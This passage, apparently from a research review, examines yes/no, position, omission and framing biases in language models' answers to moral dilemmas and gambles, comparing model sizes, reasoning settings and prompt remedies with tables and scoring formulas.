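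Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern. Without thinking, its ratings varied by only 0.14, although the word "no" dominated its yes/no answers. This is good evidence that it had a fairly stable opinion that the yes/no format obscured. However, a variation of 0.14 can still change the outcome of a close dilemma, and stable ratings may still be wrong.

In another test, the models had to say in their own words what they would do, without using "yes", "no" or an option letter. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each reply and recorded which option it chose. These two recorded the same choice for 97.5% of 23,035 replies and never recorded opposite choices. In the rest, at least one of them found no clear choice or gave no verdict.

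These choices closely followed the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations tested. Their correlation with the stance $z$ was equally high, so averaging over both wordings of a yes/no question recovers much of a model's free-text choices. But a correlation only measures whether two methods order the dilemmas similarly, so it would not reveal a lean toward inaction that was equally strong in a model's ratings and its free text.

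### No consistent trend with size or release date

The table shows the eight models that Huang tested with reasoning off. A negative total means a lean toward "no", and a negative position figure means a lean toward the option printed last. The fifth column shows the lean toward the affirmative verdict when the models answered with A or B.

| Model | Total | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict, with letters | Total at highest reasoning setting |
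|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
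| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.09 |

Huang concludes that the models' mixtures of biases do not follow a consistent order by generation or scale. The total does move closer to zero with each newer Sonnet model, from −0.91 to −0.27 to +0.07. But the newest Sonnet leans toward the affirmative verdict when it answers with letters, which the older two did not, and Opus 5, from the same generation, still leans clearly toward "no".

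The table has two pairs of models from the same generation, Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 with Opus 5. In both pairs, the larger model, judging by product tier, leaned further toward "no". However, Haiku 4.5 had a stronger position bias than Sonnet 4.5, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend with size.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of flattery, did find a trend with release date. It measured how often models agreed when a question ended in a confident tag such as "right?". Compared with a neutral question, the tag made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1-Sol 28 points less often. The older models' agreement shrank when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", so part of it was a habit of saying "yes". The two studies don't conflict, because resisting a leading question is a different skill from answering two neutral ones consistently.

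### Why a small average can mislead

A model can look unbiased because the dilemmas are easy for it. If it has a strong opinion about every case, no small pull toward a word will change its answers. Huang modelled this as

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The model's average rating of the dilemma is $\theta$, and $m$ is how far the wording shifts it. A small $s$ means that the model is decisive, switching abruptly from one answer to the other as its rating crosses the middle.

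For Haiku 4.5 without thinking, the equation for the word's pull has $m = -0.42$ and $s = 0.38$. On a dilemma that Haiku rates almost exactly neutral, it predicts that Haiku favors the greater good 26% of the time when that means "yes" and 76% when it means "no", a bias of −0.50. On a dilemma that Haiku rates +0.53, the predicted shares are 58% and 93%, a bias of −0.35.

Huang tested this on ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before reading the yes/no answers. The predicted average for the word was −0.44 and the observed average was −0.49. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, so the equation describes Haiku's overall tendency much better than its answer to any particular question.

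This affects how to interpret totals near zero. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias on yes/no questions, which is fairly good evidence that the words yes and no don't sway it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also had a total near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its total is weaker evidence. In any comparison by size, a larger model could likewise seem less biased just because it is more decisive.

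### What reasoning changed

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias of some Claude models but did not reliably remove it. Sonnet 4.5's total shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting almost eliminated the position bias, but the effect of the words yes and no remained. GPT-5.4 mini's bias grew with reasoning, from +0.01 without it to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one.

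Luna's total hardly changed, from −0.08 with no reasoning to −0.07 with low and −0.09 with high. But its lean toward the affirmative verdict with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. A test with only yes/no questions would have missed both the bias and this improvement.

Models also don't always reason when asked to. Sonnet 5 was tested with reasoning only at the low setting, and it wrote no reasoning in 99% of calls. Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) in one configuration but typically used seven. A weak effect in such configurations is little evidence of what reasoning can do.

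Even a real reduction can come partly from the model becoming more decisive. With thinking, Haiku's total fell from −0.74 to −0.42, but its fitted $s$ fell along with $m$. On a dilemma where Haiku is exactly torn, the equation gives the word a pull of −0.50 without thinking and −0.54 with it. Thinking seems to have lowered the total more by leaving Haiku torn on fewer dilemmas than by weakening the pull of "no" where it was still torn.

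### What remains of the earlier moral findings

Huang's results offer a good explanation of the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. In a test modelled on theirs, Sonnet 4.5 answered one question about a course of action and another about its opposite. When "no" was printed last, it said "no" to both in 94% of pairs. Someone who saw only one of those answers would mistake it for a moral judgment.

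The explanation may not fit the original chatbots exactly, because Huang tested none of the four and the mix of biases differs so much between models. Even if it does, the inconsistency is still a problem for a person or program that relies on a one-word answer.

The preference for inaction is a separate finding that persisted when Cheung and colleagues balanced "yes" and "no". Dolan describes a similar preference for the status quo in the chatbots' advice on whether to legalize a controversial practice that would benefit public health. Huang's stance $z$ compares the greater good with a moral rule, so it doesn't measure this preference.

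The published ratings allow a rough check, because five of the stories in the main results have both an action version and an omission version. With reasoning off (or at the high setting for the two Gemini models, which had no other), all ten models rated the greater good higher on average when it required no action, by 0.06 to 0.31 on the two-unit scale. These ratings involve no "yes" or "no", so a preference for either word can't explain the difference. But most of the difference comes from a single story about an endowment, and without that story it ranges from −0.01 to 0.14. Five stories are too few to measure omission bias in each model, let alone to compare models by size.

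## Omission bias in smaller and larger models of the same family

Lee and colleagues considered 13 paired dilemmas too few, so they built OMIT, a benchmark with 218. They also compared a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. In all three, the larger model chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma less often than the smaller one. This is the most direct evidence on whether omission bias changes with size, but the results could reflect a preference for the word "no" rather than for inaction.

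### The injured deer

In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely is with you. In the action version, the friend waits for your instruction, and the question is whether you will tell them to euthanize the deer. In the omission version, the friend is about to euthanize it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

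| Action version | Omission version | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly both times | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering both times | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

Lee and colleagues count how often each pair occurs. If $n$ is the number of scenarios with two readable answers, and $n_{NN}$ is the number in which the model said "no" twice, the three rates are

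$$\text{omission bias} = \frac{n_{NN}}{n}, \qquad \text{action bias} = \frac{n_{YY}}{n}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{n_{YN} + n_{NY}}{n}.$$

The three rates add up to 100%. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, 25% and 50%, so an omission rate above zero is not by itself evidence of a preference for inaction.

Lee and colleagues took the 680 most ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, an older collection of dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote the two versions of each scenario. GPT-4.1 mini then answered them in the role of each of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if at least one philosopher consistently favored one outcome and at least one other consistently favored the opposite.

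This selection raised the average omission rate of the eight models in the main test to about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample from all 657 usable scenarios. The rates therefore apply to hard cases. Lee and colleagues had no human participants, so a larger model's lower rate could be closer to the human rate or further from it.

### Three families, two sizes each

Each model answered the two versions in separate conversations and had to reply with only "yes" or "no". The last column of the table is the omission rate plus half the consistency rate.

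| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 58% |

The omission rate fell by 25 percentage points in Gemma, 38 in Llama and 11 in Qwen, and consistency rose by 18 to 38 points, so the larger models did not simply replace one bias with the other.

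Gemma 12B and Llama 8B have the lowest consistency scores, both below the 50% that a coin toss would give. A program that ignored the dilemmas and said "no" at random 77% of the time, as often as Gemma 12B did, would say "no" twice in 0.77² = 59% of scenarios and be consistent in 35%. Gemma 12B is not far from that, with "no" twice in 55% and consistent answers in 44%. Llama 8B is closer still, with 46% consistency, compared with 40% for a program that said "no" at random as often as it did. These two models' answers depended only weakly on the outcomes. Llama 70B's consistency of 84% is far above the 50% that random answers would give it, so part of the difference between the two Llama models is probably that the larger one was better at telling which answer led to which outcome.

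Random slips can also inflate an omission rate. If a model would normally answer "yes" and then "no", a slip on the first answer produces omission bias and a slip on the second produces action bias. Slips add about equally to both rates, so subtracting the action rate from the omission rate isolates the lean toward inaction. Between the smaller and larger models, that lean fell from 54 points to 25 in Gemma and from 44 to 6 in Llama. In Qwen it fell only from 19 to 15, less than the drop's standard error of roughly 5 points. The larger Qwen model was clearly more consistent, but it may have leaned toward inaction just as much as the smaller one.

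Lee and colleagues don't claim that omission bias generally falls as models grow. The developers may have trained and tuned the two models in a pair differently, and only one of the six models has as many as 70 billion parameters. All six are tuned chatbots, so the comparison can't show whether omission bias also falls with size in base models.

### A low omission rate without consistency

The main test included two commercial models, and an appendix adds five more models, mostly newer.

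| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 59% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 60% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 61% |

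Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission rate in the main test but contradicted itself in 29% of scenarios. In most of those, it chose to act both times. For example, it would have the friend kill the deer, but it would also stop a friend who was about to kill it. Llama 70B had a higher omission rate but was much more consistent, so ranking the two by omission rate alone would put the less consistent model first.

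Lee and colleagues call omission bias pervasive because every model gave two "no" answers in some scenarios. That description is too strong for GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which gave two "yes" answers slightly more often than two "no" answers. Occasional errors with no bias toward either answer would produce a similar pattern.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o make a fourth pair, although Lee and colleagues don't count it as a comparison of sizes. If GPT-4o is the larger model, the pair fits the pattern well, with omission rates of 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4o.

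### Four prompts meant to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt on the eight models from the main test. In the first, they asked the model to think step by step. In the second, they asked for a tentative answer, then the best case for the opposite answer, then a final answer. In the third, they also asked for a tentative answer first, but then had the model imagine the same situation with the default reversed, so that what would have happened automatically now required a decision. In the fourth, they asked the model to state a general moral principle, without the words "yes" and "no", before it considered the question.

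| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue for the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Prompting the models to think step by step removed their average bias toward inaction, leaving the omission and action rates almost equal. But the models still contradicted themselves in 28% of scenarios, compared with 36% without the prompt. Much of the apparent improvement came from replacing contradictions that favored inaction with contradictions that favored action. For example, Gemma 12B's omission rate fell from 55% to 10%, while its action rate rose from 1% to 23%.

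The prompts also made some models worse, which the averages don't show. Llama 70B, initially the most consistent of the eight models, became less consistent under all four prompts, including the two that helped on average. Its consistency fell from 84% to 75% with step-by-step thinking and to 79% when it stated a principle first. Asking for a principle first raised Llama 8B's omission rate from 49% to 90%. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to imagine the default reversed raised its omission rate from 6% to 68%.

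Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a quick answer tends to choose inaction and then defend it, whereas a model that first settles on a principle can apply it to both versions. This explanation fits the averages but not Llama 8B. They also examined the models' step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model had originally answered "no" to both versions. Of these, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to "yes" for both. The models used the language of moral principles in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that switched to "yes" for both. Such language was therefore associated with changed answers, but not specifically with consistent ones.

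The difference between model sizes was more reliable than the effect of any remedy. Under all five prompts, including the original one, the larger model in each of the three families had a lower omission rate and was more consistent. These 15 comparisons use the same six models and scenarios, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular prompt.

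### Inaction or the word "no"

OMIT uses the paired situations of Cheung and colleagues but not their reworded questions, which separated inaction from the word "no". A model that always said "no" would therefore have an omission rate of 100%. Each question also ends by asking for "yes or no" in that order, so a model that always picked the last option would have the same rate.

Adding such reworded questions would help distinguish between these explanations. For the deer, they could be "Will you leave the deer as it is?" and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" A model that prefers not to act would say "yes" to both. Swapping "yes" and "no" in half of the prompts would control for any effect of their order.

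Without those questions, the size trend could partly be a trend in how strongly models favor the word itself. Factual questions provide some evidence for this. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models on yes/no questions, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, and "yes" was correct for half of them. All of the models moderately favored "no", and across this and other question formats, the larger version of a model usually spread its answers more evenly. The 12 included Gemma 3 at 12B and 27B and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, the same sizes as in OMIT.

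The bias toward "no" may be stronger in moral dilemmas than in factual questions. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) compared yes/no questions with questions that offered two full statements to choose from. The yes/no format increased the bias toward "no" most when the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas with no agreed answer, so a smaller model that is uncertain may default to "no" for the same reason. This would also explain why choosing contested scenarios raised the omission rate, since a preference for inaction and a bias toward a word both have more effect on close decisions.

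Another hint is that GPT-4o was the only chatbot without a tendency to say "no" in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* and has the lowest omission rate of the 13 models tested on OMIT.

Other results suggest that the omission rate doesn't mostly measure a pull toward "no". Song and colleagues found that this pull was nearly unrelated to model size, although they compared only four models, each from a different developer. They also found that step-by-step thinking usually strengthened the pull, whereas step-by-step thinking halved the omission rate on OMIT.

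That explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 even less well. With reasoning turned off, it answered "no" to about 95% of Huang's approve/oppose questions when "no" came last. On OMIT, where "no" also came last, it answered "no" only 59% of the time and was consistent in 82% of scenarios. Either its tendency to answer "no" depends heavily on the kind of question, or most of the OMIT dilemmas were easy enough for the model to overcome that tendency.

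A model's bias toward "yes" or "no" does seem to depend on the kind of question. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, by Bhatt and Ivanova, reports an earlier experiment with 16 open models in which some model families leaned toward "yes" on one set of factual questions and toward "no" on another. Adding two solved examples to the prompt could also reverse the direction. So we can't correct a model's omission rate by subtracting the yes-no bias it shows on factual questions.

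*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) does not clearly show that the tendency to answer "no" shrinks with size. On English questions about legal texts, changing a choice between two labels into a yes/no question raised the count of negative answers by 190% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the smaller model had picked the first label 86% of the time, so its count of negative answers started unusually low, which makes its percentage increase larger.

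Braun's paired questions allow a better comparison. Llama 8B answered "no" to 33% of the questions asking whether it agreed with a statement and to 41% of those asking whether it disagreed. For Llama 70B, the figures were 62% and 8%. If a model answered consistently, its two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 74% for Llama 8B and 70% for Llama 70B, so both models leaned toward "yes" by similar amounts.

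A preference for the word "no" probably accounts for some of the high omission rates in the smaller models, but the evidence is too mixed to say how much. The finding that consistency rises with size is safer, because a consistent pair requires one "yes" and one "no", which a model can't achieve by favoring either word.

Answering "no" to both versions of a scenario can also be reasonable. If a friend who knows about injured animals is already preparing to euthanize the deer, that is some evidence that it is the right thing to do, and stopping them would mean overruling them. In another scenario, you owe money to a relative, and in the omission version you have already scheduled the bank transfer, which suggests that you had decided to repay the debt. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 never to use a boss or other superior as the person about to act, because a model might answer "no" out of obedience.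 But a friend's judgment or your own earlier decision can also be a reason to answer "no", so the two versions sometimes differ in relevant ways.

### Older evidence from GPT-3 and its successors

Before OMIT, researchers mostly compared models with people on dilemmas that had no mirrored version. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 papers in psychology and related fields. In 144 of them, the question was whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it was whether a harmful act was morally permissible. They gathered 25 human answers to each story and sorted the stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous".

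Larger models generally agreed with people more. On the moral stories, agreement rose from 27% for GPT-3 curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, to 42% for GPT-4. But people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that called every story ambiguous would have scored 47%. The stories on which people mostly agreed are more informative. On those, GPT-4 scored 0.74 at telling permissible from impermissible acts and curie scored 0.45, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models also differ in training and tuning, so size is only one possible reason for the gap.

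Nie and colleagues also measured how much each feature of a story swayed the answers, by taking the average rate of "yes" answers in stories with the feature and subtracting the rate in stories without it. Larger models were less like people on some features. People were more willing to accept a harmful act if it would also save the life of the person acting, and so were the small GPT-3 models babbage and curie, but larger models were not. On other features, the larger models were closer to people. For example, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm by direct physical force, such as a push. Nie and colleagues concluded that models do not necessarily copy human biases more closely as they grow.

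They also noticed that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude tended to take a very passive stance in difficult moral stories, even when acting would have saved more people. This was an early sign of the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues later measured. The observation was based on each model's explanations of about ten stories, all chosen because the model's answer had differed from people's. The stories had no mirrored versions, so the models could equally have been following a rule against causing harm.

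An effect can look much larger in a language model than in people. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports a replication with two GPT-3.5 models, using dilemmas from a well-known set in which harm is either impersonal, such as diverting a runaway trolley, or personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. People accept impersonal harm more readily. The difference was *d* = 0.69 among 30 people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003.

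The newer model's preference was not necessarily 17 times as strong as people's, because repeated answers from one model vary far less than answers from 30 different people. Dividing by that small spread can turn a modest difference in the percentages into a huge *d*. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because "no" means refusing the sacrifice in both kinds of dilemma, so a constant bias toward answering "no" would largely cancel out.

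Garcia and colleagues call this a moral framing effect, but pushing a man and diverting a trolley are different acts. Judging them differently does not violate invariance, which requires only that two descriptions of the same act receive the same judgment. The change from davinci-002 to davinci-003 is also poor evidence about the effect of model size. According to Nie and colleagues, OpenAI tuned the first on written instructions and the second with human feedback, so the extra sensitivity may have come from tuning.

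## Whether reasoning models are less swayed by framing

Two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about whether training a model to reason makes it less susceptible to framing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that switching gambles from wins to losses affected reasoning models much less than conversational ones, which changed strongly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found reasoning models no less biased than conversational ones on questions about management. Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the disagreement probably comes more from the questions and scoring than from the models.

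### Three gambles, won or lost

Ge and colleagues gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

In the loss version, the same amounts were losses. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in both orders. Some questions stated the odds, and others listed the results of 20 or 100 past plays.

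Ge and colleagues compared the answers of models and people with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. Three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that chooser. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models from the same three companies and for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people. None of the models was very human-like. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with answers that had a correlation of 0.42 to people's.

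### What the frame-consistency score rewards

To measure the effect of switching between wins and losses, Ge and colleagues defined frame consistency as

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\,p_{\text{gain}}(x) - \bigl(1 - p_{\text{loss}}(x)\bigr)\right|.$$

Here $p_{\text{gain}}(x)$ is the share of answers choosing option A when the amounts are wins, $p_{\text{loss}}(x)$ is the share choosing it when they are losses, and $X$ is the set of question versions. The formula subtracts $p_{\text{loss}}$ from 1 because the better option for wins is usually the worse one for losses. In an invented example, a model picks the 80% chance of $5,000 in 90% of answers when it is a prize and in 30% when it is a penalty. Its consistency on that pair is 1 − |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.8.

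This test differs from the disease problem, in which both wordings describe the same outcome. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes, so invariance doesn't require any particular relation between the two choices. The table applies the formula to five simple habits on the $5,000 pair.

| Habit | Takes the gamble to win | Takes the gamble on a loss | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
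| Maximizes average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes sure gains but gambles on losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always picks the option listed first (here, the gamble) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Prospect theory predicts the second habit, which earns a perfect score here but would produce a framing gap of 100 points in the disease problem. Steady caution scores zero here, although it would satisfy invariance there.

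The frame consistency score is therefore poor evidence that gain-loss framing affected conversational models more than people, one of the study's more surprising results. When the odds were stated, the human participants as a group split almost evenly on losses, which limits how low their score can go. The order of the options also strongly influenced the conversational models, and a tendency to pick the first option lowers the score even if the difference between gains and losses has no effect on the model.

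The result for reasoning models is better supported because it doesn't depend on this score alone. Their high correlations with the imaginary chooser confirm that they scored well by choosing the higher average payoff in both versions. But choosing by average gives no answer in the disease problem, where the options have equal averages, so the wording can still determine the choice, as it did for GPT-4 in Talboy and Fuller's test.

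### Mathematical training and model size

Three pairs of open models help isolate the effect of training. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each come in a conversational version and a version trained for mathematics or reasoning. In all three pairs, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was much closer to maximizing average payoff. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

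The Olmo pair complicates that conclusion. Its developers built the conversational version from an early version of the reasoning model, so it had already had some reasoning training. Either the later conversational training undid the effect, or the effect depends on whether a model still works through a problem before it answers. When the odds were stated, the early reasoning version already behaved much like the finished one, which suggests that the example answers used in the first stage of tuning had more influence than the later stages.

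Asking conversational models for mathematics did not make them choose like reasoning models. Most conversational models came closer to maximizing payoff when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but a request for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The reasoning models' advantage depended on stated odds. When Ge and colleagues replaced these with lists of past results, most of the open reasoning models moved sharply away from maximizing payoff, although GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little.

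Larger open models were generally both more human-like and closer to maximizing average payoff than smaller ones. Both trends can occur together because the two standards are almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.14. Erratic answers will correlate poorly with both standards, and if a model's answers become more systematic as it grows, both correlations can rise.

There is little evidence on size, however, because the open models ranged only from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and only Olmo came in two sizes of the same generation and type. When the odds were stated, the two Olmo reasoning models behaved almost identically, and both nearly always maximized payoff. Size made less difference than whether a model was the conversational or reasoning version.

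### Management questions and reasoning budgets

Kraishan tested whether a model becomes less biased when it reasons for longer. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases, and 12,350 calls to seven models. Four were reasoning models, and each had a conversational counterpart. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off.

The framing questions came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each question presents a percentage favorably or unfavorably, and the model responds with a rating on a seven-point scale. For example, a manager might read that 80% of a supplier's deliveries arrive on time or that 20% arrive late. Both sentences describe the same supplier, so these questions test invariance more directly than Ge and colleagues' gambles do. But they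 involve no choice between a sure option and a gamble, and no calculation shows what the rating should be.

Kraishan requested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many the models used. The table shows the averages.

| Reasoning model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
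| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | – | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Reasoning could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and it often exceeded the lowest limit. GPT-5.1's reasoning was equally short at every limit above zero. Only Claude's reasoning grew noticeably with the limit, and it stayed far below the two higher limits.

Across all six biases, the reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than their counterparts'. The average difference was 0.031 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could be due to chance. No model's bias reliably fell as the model used more tokens. Kraishan also found no reliable change for framing alone, but five questions are only enough to reveal a large change.

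This is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning is not a general fix for bias. The evidence about long reasoning is weaker, because GPT-5.1 stopped after about 118 tokens and the other models' averages hardly changed between the two highest limits.

### When a framing effect runs backwards

Kraishan scored each question as

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1},$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average answers to the question's two versions, known as control and treatment, and $n$ is the number of answer options. The factor $k$ is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. For framing, the average score was −0.336, and all seven models had negative averages. On a seven-point scale, that is a shift of about two points in the direction opposite to people's.

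A reversed effect is still an effect. In the table below, three invented models rate the same supplier on a seven-point scale.

| Invented model | Favorable wording | Unfavorable wording | Signed score | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Human direction | 5 | 3 | +0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reversed | 3 | 5 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Only the unaffected model satisfies invariance. The reversed model is less human-like than the model that shifts in the same direction as people, but its ratings depend just as much on the wording. A test for only the human mistake would count the reversed model as resistant to framing. Averages can also hide reversals, since equal shifts in opposite directions on two questions have a signed average of zero.

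Reversals also occur in other experiments. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B named lower prices for selling than for buying. Jev's probabilities on Imperatrice and colleagues' edited framing problem also showed a reversed framing effect.

Kraishan's framing result may not be a true reversal. On the same benchmark, Malberg and colleagues had found an average score of +0.41 across 20 older models, all of which showed a human-like effect. Both studies multiply the difference between the control and treatment answers by $k$, but Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan subtracts the control from the treatment. Kraishan applied the benchmark's $k$ "as specified" and states that positive scores indicate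 a human-like effect, but does not describe adjusting $k$ for the new order of subtraction. If the values of $k$ stayed the same, a human-like framing effect would have a negative score.

Kraishan suggests that the difference may come from the newer models, the small sample of questions or the use of ten answers per question, among other possible causes. Heavy preference tuning might also have pushed the models past neutrality. But when Zhang and colleagues tested high-stakes advice, describing a probability as a loss raised the average risk rating in all seven of their models, as one would expect in people. A reversal as uniform as Kraishan's therefore needs checking against the raw ratings. Reversing the order of subtraction would change the sign of the shift but not its size, so the finding that wording affects Kraishan's models is more secure than the finding that it affects them in the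 opposite direction from people.

The older benchmark results also show no clear effect of size. Malberg and colleagues' models include seven pairs from the same family and generation. The larger model had a smaller framing effect than the other model in four pairs and a larger effect in three. Where model sizes are undisclosed, this comparison uses product tier instead.

### Framing questions with a correct answer

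Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found a clear benefit from reasoning training, but on a different kind of framing question. They tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Their example framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so choosing the second counts as bias.

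Framing resistance is the percentage of answers that do not show the bias. The table compares conversational models with reasoning models of the same size. Most of the reasoning models are Qwen and Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Size | Conversational model | Resistance | Reasoning model | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Qwen2.5 | 36% | R1-trained Qwen | 69% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 42% | R1-trained Llama | 71% |
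| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 37% | R1-trained Qwen | 83% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 60% | R1-trained Qwen | 87% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 60% | QwQ-32B | 82% |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 70% | R1-trained Llama | 72% |

The advantage was large up to 32 billion parameters but only 2 points at 70 billion. The conversational GPT-4.1 reached 81% without reasoning training, about the same as the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable gain on the other seven biases, so reasoning training probably did not make the models more careful in general.

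The surgeon question suggests a simpler explanation, which is that reasoning models are trained to work through steps like subtracting 11 from 100, and a model that does this before answering will get the question right. The question also doesn't compare a model's answers to two equivalent wordings, so a wrong choice could come from an arithmetic slip. The score counts only answers in the human direction as biased, so it doesn't measure reversed effects. A model could therefore do well on Knipper and colleagues' test and still change its ratings with the wording in Kraishan's test.

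Knipper and colleagues report that larger models generally resisted all eight biases better, but that the benefit levelled off above about 32 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, average resistance across the biases was 69% at both 32 and 72 billion parameters, while resistance to framing fell from 60% to 56%. Qwen2.5 is the only family in the study with a 32-billion model and a larger one of the same type, so the levelling-off could be specific to Qwen.

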